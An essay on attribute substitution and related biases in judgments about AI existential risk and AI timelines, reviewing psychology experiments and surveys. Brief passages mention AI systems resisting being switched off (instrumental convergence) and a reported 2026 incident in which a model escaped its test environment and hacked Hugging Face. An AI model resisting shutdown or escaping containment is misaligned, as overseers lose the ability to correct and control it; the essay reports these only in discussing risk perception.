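# Attribute substitution in judgments about AI timelines and existential risk

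## What attribute substitution is, and how a 2008 chapter applied such biases to global risks

Attribute substitution occurs when a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the swap. Psychologists use the idea to explain a wide range of systematic errors. In debates about artificial intelligence, people on several sides use it mostly to accuse their opponents of making this swap when they judge existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) or offer an AI timeline (a forecast of when some defined level of AI will exist). The accusation seems plausible because both questions are hard and there are easier, related questions that people could answer instead. But much of the evidence behind it comes from experiments about birds, stocks and power stations.

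The standard account dates from 2002, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out three conditions for attribute substitution. First, the target attribute, the one the person has to judge, must be hard to assess. Second, a related attribute must come to mind easily, either because the person perceives it automatically or because something has just brought it up. Third, the person's slower, reflective thinking must fail to catch and correct the substitution.

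How popular will the president be in six months? Answering this target question properly requires a view about the economy, coming scandals and much else. People tend to answer a much easier substitute question, how popular the president is today, and believe they have made a forecast. Current popularity is some evidence of future popularity, but the ease of the answer may make people overconfident. The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing the idea on Econlib in 2012, thought that substitution explained both why his students held absurd views about the economy and why they felt so sure of them.

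The failure of reflection is easiest to see in a simple arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, and anyone who stops to add up the prices will see that ten is wrong.

Kahneman thought the most direct evidence came from an experiment he and Amos Tversky published in 1973 about a fictional graduate student, Tom W. One group read a sketch of his personality and rated how closely he resembled a typical student in each of nine fields. Another group rated how likely he was to be studying each field, and a third estimated how many students each field had. Because the sketch was vague and unreliable, the ratings of likelihood should have depended heavily on the size of the fields. Instead, they matched the ratings of resemblance almost perfectly.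 The researchers had measured resemblance, the easy attribute, in a separate group, so they did not have to guess what it was.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied findings like Kahneman and Frederick's to threats to civilisation as a whole. He mentions substitution only in passing, when he remarks that people are not aware of "substituting" resemblance for probability. Of the about ten biases he covers, the affect heuristic and scope neglect bear most directly on how people weigh a new technology. He also comments briefly on the influence of films and over-detailed scenarios. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was extrapolating, and wrote that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet, but that there should be.

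### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is the use of a general good or bad feeling about something to judge its risks and benefits. In reality, risks and benefits are separate and sometimes rise together, since few people would tolerate a technology that was both dangerous and useless. But people tend to rate the benefits as low when they rate the risks as high, and vice versa.

Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested whether information about a technology's risk would change people's judgments of its benefit, and vice versa. Participants read a text that made, say, nuclear power sound riskier, safer, more useful or less useful. Yudkowsky stresses that the information about risk had no logical bearing on benefit, or the information about benefit on risk. Yet texts that raised judged risk lowered judged benefit, and texts that raised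 judged benefit lowered judged risk. In a separate study, time pressure strengthened this inverse relation, as one would expect if people rely on a feeling when they have no time to deliberate. They would then be answering a substitute question, something like "How do I feel about nuclear power?"

Yudkowsky also cites Ganzach, who reported in 2001 that analysts judging unfamiliar stocks expected the highest returns from those they rated least risky. This is the reverse of ordinary economic theory, in which investors earn more for bearing risk. The analysts' judgments of familiar stocks were consistent with the theory.

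He then offers himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He rated biotechnology as less beneficial than nanotechnology and worried about it more. After much closer study, his ranking of the benefits had hardly changed, but his ranking of the dangers had reversed. This is weak evidence, because we can't tell from his recollection whether his feelings influenced his early judgments or he simply didn't know the arguments.

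The experiment on information has replicated well, with one exception. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) reported a close replication that they had preregistered, fixing the design and analysis in advance. They analysed the answers of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read texts that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated everything again. Reading that risks were high lowered judged benefit by about 1.0 point on average, and reading that risks were low raised it by 0.7. Reading that benefits were high lowered judged risk by 0.6, but reading that benefits were low barely changed it. Yudkowsky had reported the inverse effect for every kind of information, but Efendic and colleagues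 note that the original data also seem to lack it when people read that benefits were low.

Their main correlations are strong, at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. But each is calculated from twelve points, one for every combination of text and technology, so they do not show how closely the two judgments are related in individual people.

The mechanism also remains uncertain. Efendic and colleagues did not show that feeling carries the effect from one rating to the other, and they say that the original researchers did not show it either. People may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The team also did not repeat the study of time pressure. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) provide some support in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*. They found the inverse relation under different ways of asking and in domains from health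 to economics. Its strength varied with people's capacity for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer, which the bat-and-ball problem tests. One would expect such a link from Kahneman and Frederick's third condition.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or become in the next ten years. Those who saw more risk saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements, but its average ratings match the public sample's to the decimal, so it is evidently a reanalysis of the same survey, not independent confirmation.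 *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which used small samples from two countries, reports correlations of −0.50 among 60 Chinese participants and −0.34 among Germans, the latter just short of statistical significance.

These numbers could easily arise without any error in judgment. For example, one of the 71 statements was that AI considers humans a threat, and a person who rates that as both risky and useless is not making a mistake. The weaker relation among experts resembles Ganzach's finding for familiar stocks, but Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own networks, and experts differ from the public in many ways besides knowledge.

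The survey is also a poor guide to judgments of likelihood, which most arguments about AI catastrophe are about. Among the public, a person's overall sense of whether the developments were good or bad had almost no relation to how likely that person thought they were (0.04). Experts who viewed the developments more favourably, however, also tended to think them more likely (0.39). Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would a career spent on things one has good reason to expect. The near-zero figure for the public doesn't rule out that their feelings affected their judgments of likelihood. A bad feeling about AI could make the grim statements seem more likely and the cheerful ones less likely, and an average over both would hide the effect.

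### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency to value solving a problem almost the same even when its size changes by a large factor. In the best-known demonstration, from 1993, three groups of people were asked how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 when people were told that 2,000 birds drown each year, $78 for 20,000 birds, and $88 for 200,000. The effect also appears when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, a factor of about 600, but the amount people would pay to deal with it rose only by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23.

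According to an explanation Yudkowsky cites from Kahneman and two colleagues, the question about the ponds makes people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and the feeling this picture arouses determines the payment. The target question is what saving 200,000 birds is worth, and the substitute is how strongly one feels about a single oil-soaked bird. Every group pictures the same bird, so the payments are the same too. Where size makes some difference, as with the water, Kahneman and his colleagues suppose that it adds a little to the emotion the picture arouses instead of multiplying it. Yudkowsky applies the point to catastrophes, arguing that a risk that grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million does not make anyone ten times as determined to stop it.

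Researchers have repeatedly found scope neglect in studies of what people will pay for public goods, and protection from global catastrophe is a public good. However, those studies measure how much people value an outcome, so they do not bear directly on how likely people think it is. Scope neglect can also produce errors in either direction, since a person who answers from one fixed mental picture can overrate a small threat as easily as underrate a vast one.

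A decade later, researchers began to run the experiments Yudkowsky had asked for. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit between three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from the second to the third was far worse than the step from the first to the second, because extinction removes the whole future. Only 23% of the British participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order agreed that the second step was worse. The share rose to 50% when the researchers added a short reminder to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a long and wonderful future for any survivors. In an American sample, the corresponding shares were 19%, 39% and 67%. Oxford students did not get the version with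 the reminder, but the share among them rose from 37% to 77% when the wonderful future was described.

The majority in the plain version were not neglecting scope, at least in deaths, because the step to 80% kills four times as many people as the step from 80% to extinction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people attend to the immediate victims and overlook the future. In support, they found that significantly more people in both countries judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the share doubled in Britain, but the rise in the American sample was just short of statistically significant. The effect of the reminder is the most revealing, because it influenced many people without telling them anything they could not have worked out. Even so, "how bad is it?" is a moral question, and someone who believes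 that the deaths of living people matter most has answered it as asked. Half of the British participants still held that view after the reminder.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, avoided this difficulty by setting a problem with a provably best answer. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats. For each threat *i* they learned the present chance of surviving it, *s*, and how much money would improve that chance, *a*. The aim was to survive all three, so the chances multiply, and with *v* for the amount spent on each threat the quantity to maximise is

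(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃).

Factoring out each *a* leaves a product of terms of the form *s*/*a* + *v*. With a fixed budget, this product is largest when its terms are as close to equal as the budget allows. Money should therefore go first to the threat with the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*, so, other things equal, the threat people are least likely to survive should get the most. This can feel wrong, but raising one chance of survival from 4% to 9% does more good than raising another from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both threats is 3.6% (9% × 40%) in the first case and 3.2% (4% × 80%) in the second.

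The 2,072 participants spread their money too evenly. They rightly favoured the threats on which money would do more, but they gave far too little weight to the present chance of survival. In a simple model of their choices, the present chance of survival had a weight of 0.97, compared with 3.63 under the best plan, and the effect of money had a weight of 2.39, compared with 2.98. The results did not change when the researchers described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster, or when they printed the factor by which full funding would multiply each chance. Elga and colleagues suspect that people use rules of thumb suited to sums, but a model of people who maximise the sum of the chances did not fit the choices either. The researchers leave the cause open, so they have shown a definite error but have not identified the easier question, if any, that people were answering.

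The newest experiments come closest to addressing likelihood. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about a city of one million people. When both groups then weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other causes, they gave it practically the same priority (0.54 and 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3), and chance could easily explain the difference.

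That result is weaker evidence than it seems that people's answers don't depend on their stated reasons. The share of people whose threshold lay above their own estimate of the risk fell only from 75% to 63%. Only about one person in eight had any reason to change priorities, so the average would have moved little even if everyone were consistent. A further experiment by Coleman and colleagues provides stronger evidence. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but priorities did not change. The researchers think these priorities may be fairly fixed, though they do not rule out that beliefs about likelihood play some part.

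### Telling a substitution from a story about one

The picture of the oil-soaked bird could explain why people offered about the same amount however many birds were at stake. Yudkowsky mentions two other possible explanations. People may pay enough to give themselves a warm glow, or they may have a set sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it to any environmental cause that comes up. People would be answering a different easy question in each case, and the three averages are consistent with all three explanations.

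Commenters under Caplan's post on Econlib raised the general form of this objection. They asked whether there was any fallacy that substitution could not explain, and one called it a universal solvent. A critic can take any answer, find something it correlates with, and claim that the speaker was really answering a question about that. On this view, "substitution" only restates that people use shortcuts.

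The idea does make a modest prediction that could turn out false. When people answer a difficult question immediately, they are probably answering a simplified version of it. This gives people a reason to distrust their own quick answers. But it does not identify the easier question, which has to be studied case by case. Anyone who accuses others of answering a particular easier question needs to do that study. Caplan himself proposed experiments to find out which substitutions his students make.

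Such experiments can look for three signs. The clearest is that an irrelevant change in the easy attribute changes the answer, as when reading about the dangers of nuclear power lowers people's opinion of its usefulness. Another is that a relevant change in the target doesn't change the answer, as when people offer the same money to save a hundred times as many birds. The last is that equivalent wordings of one question get different answers. Yudkowsky cites a study of airport safety in which people gave more support to equipment that would save "98% of 150 lives" than to equipment that would save "150 lives", even though the first would save fewer. This is presumably because 98% is clearly close to the top of its scale. By contrast, Elga and colleagues got the same allocations when they reworded their problems.

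If people's answers stay the same when the target attribute changes, or change when only the wording does, something other than the target is influencing them, but these signs don't show what it is. To identify the substitute, researchers have to vary the suspected easier attribute while holding everything else constant. The surveys of attitudes to AI didn't vary anything, so their correlations can't identify the substitute, however large they are.

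Attribute substitution is not always an error, even when it has been shown to occur. One of Caplan's commenters pointed to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that simple rules sometimes work better than more laborious methods. For example, a fielder catches a ball by following a rule about where to look, without computing where it will land.

Yudkowsky ends his survey of biases with a section called "A final caution", where he warns that any true idea that makes a person uncomfortable will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. He asks critics to begin with the facts: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example is a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A reviewer may correctly call the book apocalyptic and its author naive, but the yearly chance of an impact has to be estimated from astronomy and the historical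 record. Likewise, a person who fears AI out of general dread, or one who dismisses the danger out of general fondness for technology, may have answered the wrong question and still be right about AI.

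## Judging likelihood by whether a claim sounds like science fiction or who is making it

People who argue about AI catastrophe often accuse one another of asking whether it sounds like science fiction, or whether they trust the people who warn of it, instead of asking how likely it is. Both questions have some bearing on likelihood, so considering them is not necessarily a mistake, but relying on them alone would be.

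### Does it sound like science fiction?

In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed existential risk from AI as "just science fiction". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side of the debate, replies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that a 1969 moon landing would have seemed like science fiction to someone in 1920, as would the abilities of the language model GPT-4 to someone in 2017. His examples show that something can resemble science fiction and still happen, but not that the resemblance is irrelevant to how likely it is, since novelists have also written about time machines.

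Yudkowsky examined this kind of dismissal in a September 2007 essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it seems absurd. Yudkowsky thinks this is often reasonable, because it spares people examining ideas that are not worth their time. It becomes a bias when it overrides better information. For example, most things fall when released, so a rising helium balloon might seem absurd, but anyone who knows why things fall can work out that the balloon will rise. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans, and refuses to think any further.

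Yudkowsky also argues that the future has consistently been absurd by the standards of the past. This argument is less convincing, because people remember the absurd predictions that came true and rarely count the ones that failed. A claim's absurdity can therefore be a fair reason to start with a low estimate of its likelihood, but it is a poor reason to ignore a specific argument about how advanced AI would behave.

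Fiction may also make a risk seem more likely than it is. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 after the lower number and 45 after the higher one. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they know to be irrelevant and adjust too little. Yudkowsky reasons that if a glimpse of a wheel can have this effect, a whole film should have a larger one. He says journalists who mention *The Terminator* in stories about AI don't treat it as a prophecy, but recall it as if it were a historical case that might well happen again. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence". He cites no experiment in which a film changed anyone's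 estimate of a risk from AI, so the step from the wheel to films is an extrapolation. He also points out that films could reassure people, because in films the world is usually saved.

Yudkowsky also suspects that talk of extinction puts people in a different frame of mind, a "separate magisterium" of myths and novels. People who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and say that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They also stop expecting detailed predictions to require expertise. He offers this only as an anecdotal observation. The remark about what humanity deserves is about how bad extinction would be, so someone could make it whatever they think the likelihood is.

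There is better evidence that adding a story can raise a probability estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting congress in July 1982 and reported it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The participants were 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and each group saw only one statement, according to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other rated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone.

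No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way for relations to collapse that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's estimates were too low, and the added detail helped the second group. On either reading, the estimates depended on whether the statement included a specific scenario.

Yudkowsky cites a similar result in which business students about to travel to Bangkok offered to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip.

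A detailed story about an AI takeover has the same weakness as the statement about Poland. Every detail makes the story more convincing and less probable. But extinction could happen in many ways, and a single story covers only one of them. People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance of all seven is only 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. A reader of one vivid scenario could therefore overrate that scenario and underrate the total risk. A reader who finds a flaw in the scenario may wrongly conclude that there is no risk. Yudkowsky adds that detailed reassurances mislead in the same way, because an argument that five safeguards keep humanity safe may need all five to hold.

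Researchers have tested the influence of fiction directly, with mixed results. In an experiment described in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether calling them "killer robots" changed the answers. As a reminder of science fiction, half the sample first reported which science fiction films and series they had seen. The other half reported this afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect overall, but people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The researchers controlled who got the reminder but not who had watched the films, so fans may have been more opposed for other reasons.

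*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* found a relation in the other direction. Among 287 people, some of them surveyed at a London cinema event, those who had seen more of twelve robot films had a more positive attitude to robots, even though half of the films portrayed robots negatively. Again, people who like robots may choose to watch films about them. The three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) do show an effect of fiction, but on political attitudes. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action but did not reduce their trust in politics.

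The closest test of a vivid AI scenario is in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and gave each of them one of four texts at random. One was a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Their views barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not significant. But only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The drama may also have put some participants off, as one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization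 of events".

### Who is saying it?

In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger published a list of eight heuristics that lead people to dismiss worries about an AI takeover. He accepted that people need such heuristics, because nobody has time to examine every alarming idea. The first is "Outsiders not experts", the impression that only people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking are worried. Another is "It's straight out of science fiction". The other six are that prophets of technological doom have usually been wrong, that nobody can describe a concrete threat, that the claim is untestable, that it is too extreme, that it doesn't fit researchers' experience with their own systems, and that it concerns a future too distant to plan for.

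Krueger wrote the eight heuristics in the voice of someone who had barely encountered the arguments, and he thought many of the heuristics rested on misunderstandings. Some commenters found this unfair. One wanted him to separate the misunderstandings from the heuristics that point to real difficulties. This commenter wrote that good work is much easier when ideas can be tested quickly, and that a danger humanity may face only once offers no such tests. That difficulty had kept the commenter out of the field for years. Another commenter, who knew the arguments well, still found six of the heuristics compelling, leaving out the ones about outsiders and science fiction.

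The entry about outsiders is factually wrong. Among Field's participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in safety were perhaps more likely to respond. But even a much lower rate of agreement would refute the idea that no expert is worried.

In a later article, *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger argued that researchers had been too quick to call outsiders ignorant, when they often didn't know the arguments themselves. Field's survey offers some support. Of the participants, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Those who knew more about it were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation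 is weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Now that the heads of AI companies are issuing warnings, critics are more likely to question their motives than their expertise. In late 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Politicians were already impatient with AI leaders. In October, Curi (2026) had described them in *Washington's message to AI execs* as a growing political liability.

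Sacks's charge is about a policy and does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Rules could protect Anthropic from competitors even if the danger is grave, and a small danger wouldn't prove that Amodei had selfish motives. A substitution would occur only if someone concluded that catastrophe is unlikely because the plan is self-serving. Häggström discusses a comparable argument by the philosopher Émile Torres, who says that safety advocates can't be trusted because their movement shares its intellectual roots with the movement to build AI as fast as possible. That might be a reason not to put safety advocates in charge, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

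Still, motives do matter to someone who has only a speaker's word to go on. What counts is how much more often the speaker would give a warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener starts with an estimate of 10%. The listener believes that advocates would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is real, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't, because alarm brings them attention or money. In 1,000 such cases, the risk would be real in 100, and the advocates would warn in 90 of them. It would not be real in the other 900, and they would warn in 540 of those. After a warning, the estimate should therefore be

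90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%.

Now suppose the listener decides that the advocates would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings then carry no information, so the estimate stays at 10%. Learning that a speaker is biased removes the reason to raise the estimate to 14%, but it gives no reason to lower it below 10%. The warnings would justify a lower estimate only if the advocates were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

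Trust in a speaker is evidence to the extent that it reflects how well the speaker's warnings match the actual danger. It becomes a substitute when a listener's opinion of the speaker shifts their estimate more than the speaker's reliability justifies, or when they rely on that opinion instead of examining an argument they could have checked. The public has to rely on trust when a company head describes an unreleased model that no outsider has seen. But people can examine an argument about why AI systems might resist being switched off, and its quality doesn't depend on who makes it.

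To find out whether people make this substitution, researchers would have to attribute the same statement to different speakers. The available studies of AI risk changed other things as well. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

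The incident was much more persuasive than the testimony, and it horrified many participants. They also brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script had mentioned Hollywood. For these groups, a resemblance to films evidently didn't make the risk seem silly. But the participants may have been responding sensibly to Engagious's switch from testimony to an event, which is better evidence. In the first round, people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is another reason to separate judgments of policy from judgments of likelihood.

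Other studies have the same limitation. Field's participants found an excerpt by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell the most plausible of the four texts, but the texts made different arguments. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, who saw items such as a video of Musk, a CNN report on Hawking or an article from Vox. The share whose awareness of the risk rose ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys, but the items differed in length and content as well as in speaker. The researchers also counted every fall in awareness as "no effect", so some of the rises may be due to chance.

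### Do believers substitute too?

People who think a catastrophe is likely may also be answering an easier question, something like "Would my life mean more if this were true?" One former believer, trained in mathematics and computer science, recalled already having money, respect and enjoyable work, and wanting only cosmic significance beyond that. Work on existential risk offered it, because if the danger was real, this person's efforts might decide whether the universe would be full of happiness or empty of life.

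The same person blamed misleading language. They argued that "self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows its makers' rules, and that no argument for AI risk stayed convincing after this kind of translation. But programmers don't write out the rules that a modern AI system follows, and the translation assumes that such a system can't come to pursue goals of its own, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

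Such a confession is weak evidence, about as weak as Yudkowsky's memory of his early feelings about AI, because people who have changed their minds tend to think poorly of their old reasons. The wish for a meaningful life can also lead people to dismiss the risk. A commenter on Krueger's list noted that AI researchers who accept the risk may have to see their own profession, the source of their income and status, as harmful, and it is easier to dismiss the arguments.

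Loyalty to a community could raise estimates without anyone being dishonest. In the example, one warning raised the estimate from 10% to 14%. Warnings from three advocates who had reached their views independently would raise it to about 27%, but if two of them were only repeating the first, it should stay at 14%. Members of a close community can easily mistake repetition for confirmation, as can the staff of a laboratory where everyone finds the danger laughable.

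Field's results are consistent with loyalty of this kind. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Beliefs also clustered, with those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals tending to think that people could always switch it off. Group loyalty would produce this pattern, but so would consistent reasoning, since a tool without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

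An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether people are persuaded by an argument or by the person making it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and answered questions and objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

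Newcomers would answer like this whether they trusted an impressive speaker or had just heard good arguments for the first time. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher numbers. They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign of greater clarity. But people might also feel surer after answering an easier question.

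Häggström speculates that speakers who dismiss the risk and routinely open their talks with a joke about *The Terminator* may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and he raises it only after arguing that the critics' arguments are weak. Critics of the safety movement could speculate in the same way about the psychology of its members.

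Knowing about biases may not help either side much. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which students judged arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this because they had more facts to argue with. He worries that teaching readers about another bias only gives them something else to accuse their opponents of. His chapter also describes his own earlier claim that there was a 90% chance of AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008 this seemed to him "like complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where he had got the numbers.

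## Judging when advanced AI will arrive by how impressive current systems seem

To estimate when AI will be able to do every job as well as a person, one has to judge how fast the field will move and what obstacles remain. It is much easier to recall the last chatbot one used. If it wrote a working program in a minute, advanced AI seems close, and if it bungled a seating plan, advanced AI seems far off. People who distrust a timeline, whether long or short, often allege that its author answered "How impressive, or how clumsy, is the model I just used?" instead of "When will AI reach this level?"

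How impressive a current system seems is some evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, since a machine that already does half of a job probably has less far to go than one that can't start it. But the date also depends on how fast the technology is improving, which people can't learn from a single session with a chatbot. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could destroy humanity. The column attributes the difference to the first group's focus on daily use and the second group's focus on the technology's trajectory.

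### "Decades" as a measure of difficulty

Yudkowsky made the accusation against AI researchers themselves in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Heads of research laboratories were then writing popular articles saying AGI was decades away, and Yudkowsky found that they usually gave one of three reasons: they did not know how to build it with present technology, they knew how much painstaking work it took to get present systems to do anything, or they used those systems every day and saw how stupid they still were. All three reasons are about present technology, and Yudkowsky concluded that when these researchers said "decades", they were reporting "how long it feels to them like it would take" with the tools and knowledge they already had.

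He also argues that this feeling is almost no help in predicting the date, because researchers' work feels about as hard when AGI is two years away as when it is fifty years away. Tools improve quickly. He asked on Twitter how far back you would have to go for one computer science graduate today to be able to do, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier never feel the work getting easier, because nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week, so they move on to the next difficult thing.

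Yudkowsky gives historical examples of inventors and scientists who wrongly thought a technology was distant or impossible. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow, laborious work. Yudkowsky reasons that if people at the centre of a project could be so wrong, outsiders will do worse, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know and most people judge by what they know themselves.

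Yudkowsky, however, chose these anecdotes because the breakthrough came soon afterwards. A fair test would collect many forecasts by scientists, including those about inventions that took a century or never came, and check whether forecasts of "fifty years" were informative on average. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. Fermi's statement is a weaker example than it looks, because someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. The quotations also do not show what these men were thinking. Wright may have been reporting how hard flight felt, or giving a considered estimate that turned out to be wrong.

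Yudkowsky could not name a source for the numbers in his own abandoned forecast of AI by 2025, the same fault he later found in the researchers' "decades". That forecast didn't come from being impressed by current systems, because the AI of the time was far too limited. The essay's criticism also applies to people who expect AGI soon. Yudkowsky thinks that most talk of AGI being near or far isn't based on any model of progress, and he doubts that anyone can confidently forecast such breakthroughs more than a year or two ahead. The essay therefore doesn't support the conclusion that AGI must be close.

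### One question, two dates

The essay also cites a survey, published in 2017 by Katja Grace and colleagues, that asked 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences in 2015 when AI would overtake human workers. Some, chosen at random, estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. The others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years.

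Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the gap was still 69 years, with 50% dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The researchers gave different answers to equivalent wordings, which is one sign of substitution but poor evidence that they were judging by current systems. The wordings were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally impressed by the AI of the day. A difference in impressions can't explain the gap unless the wording led people to think of different systems.

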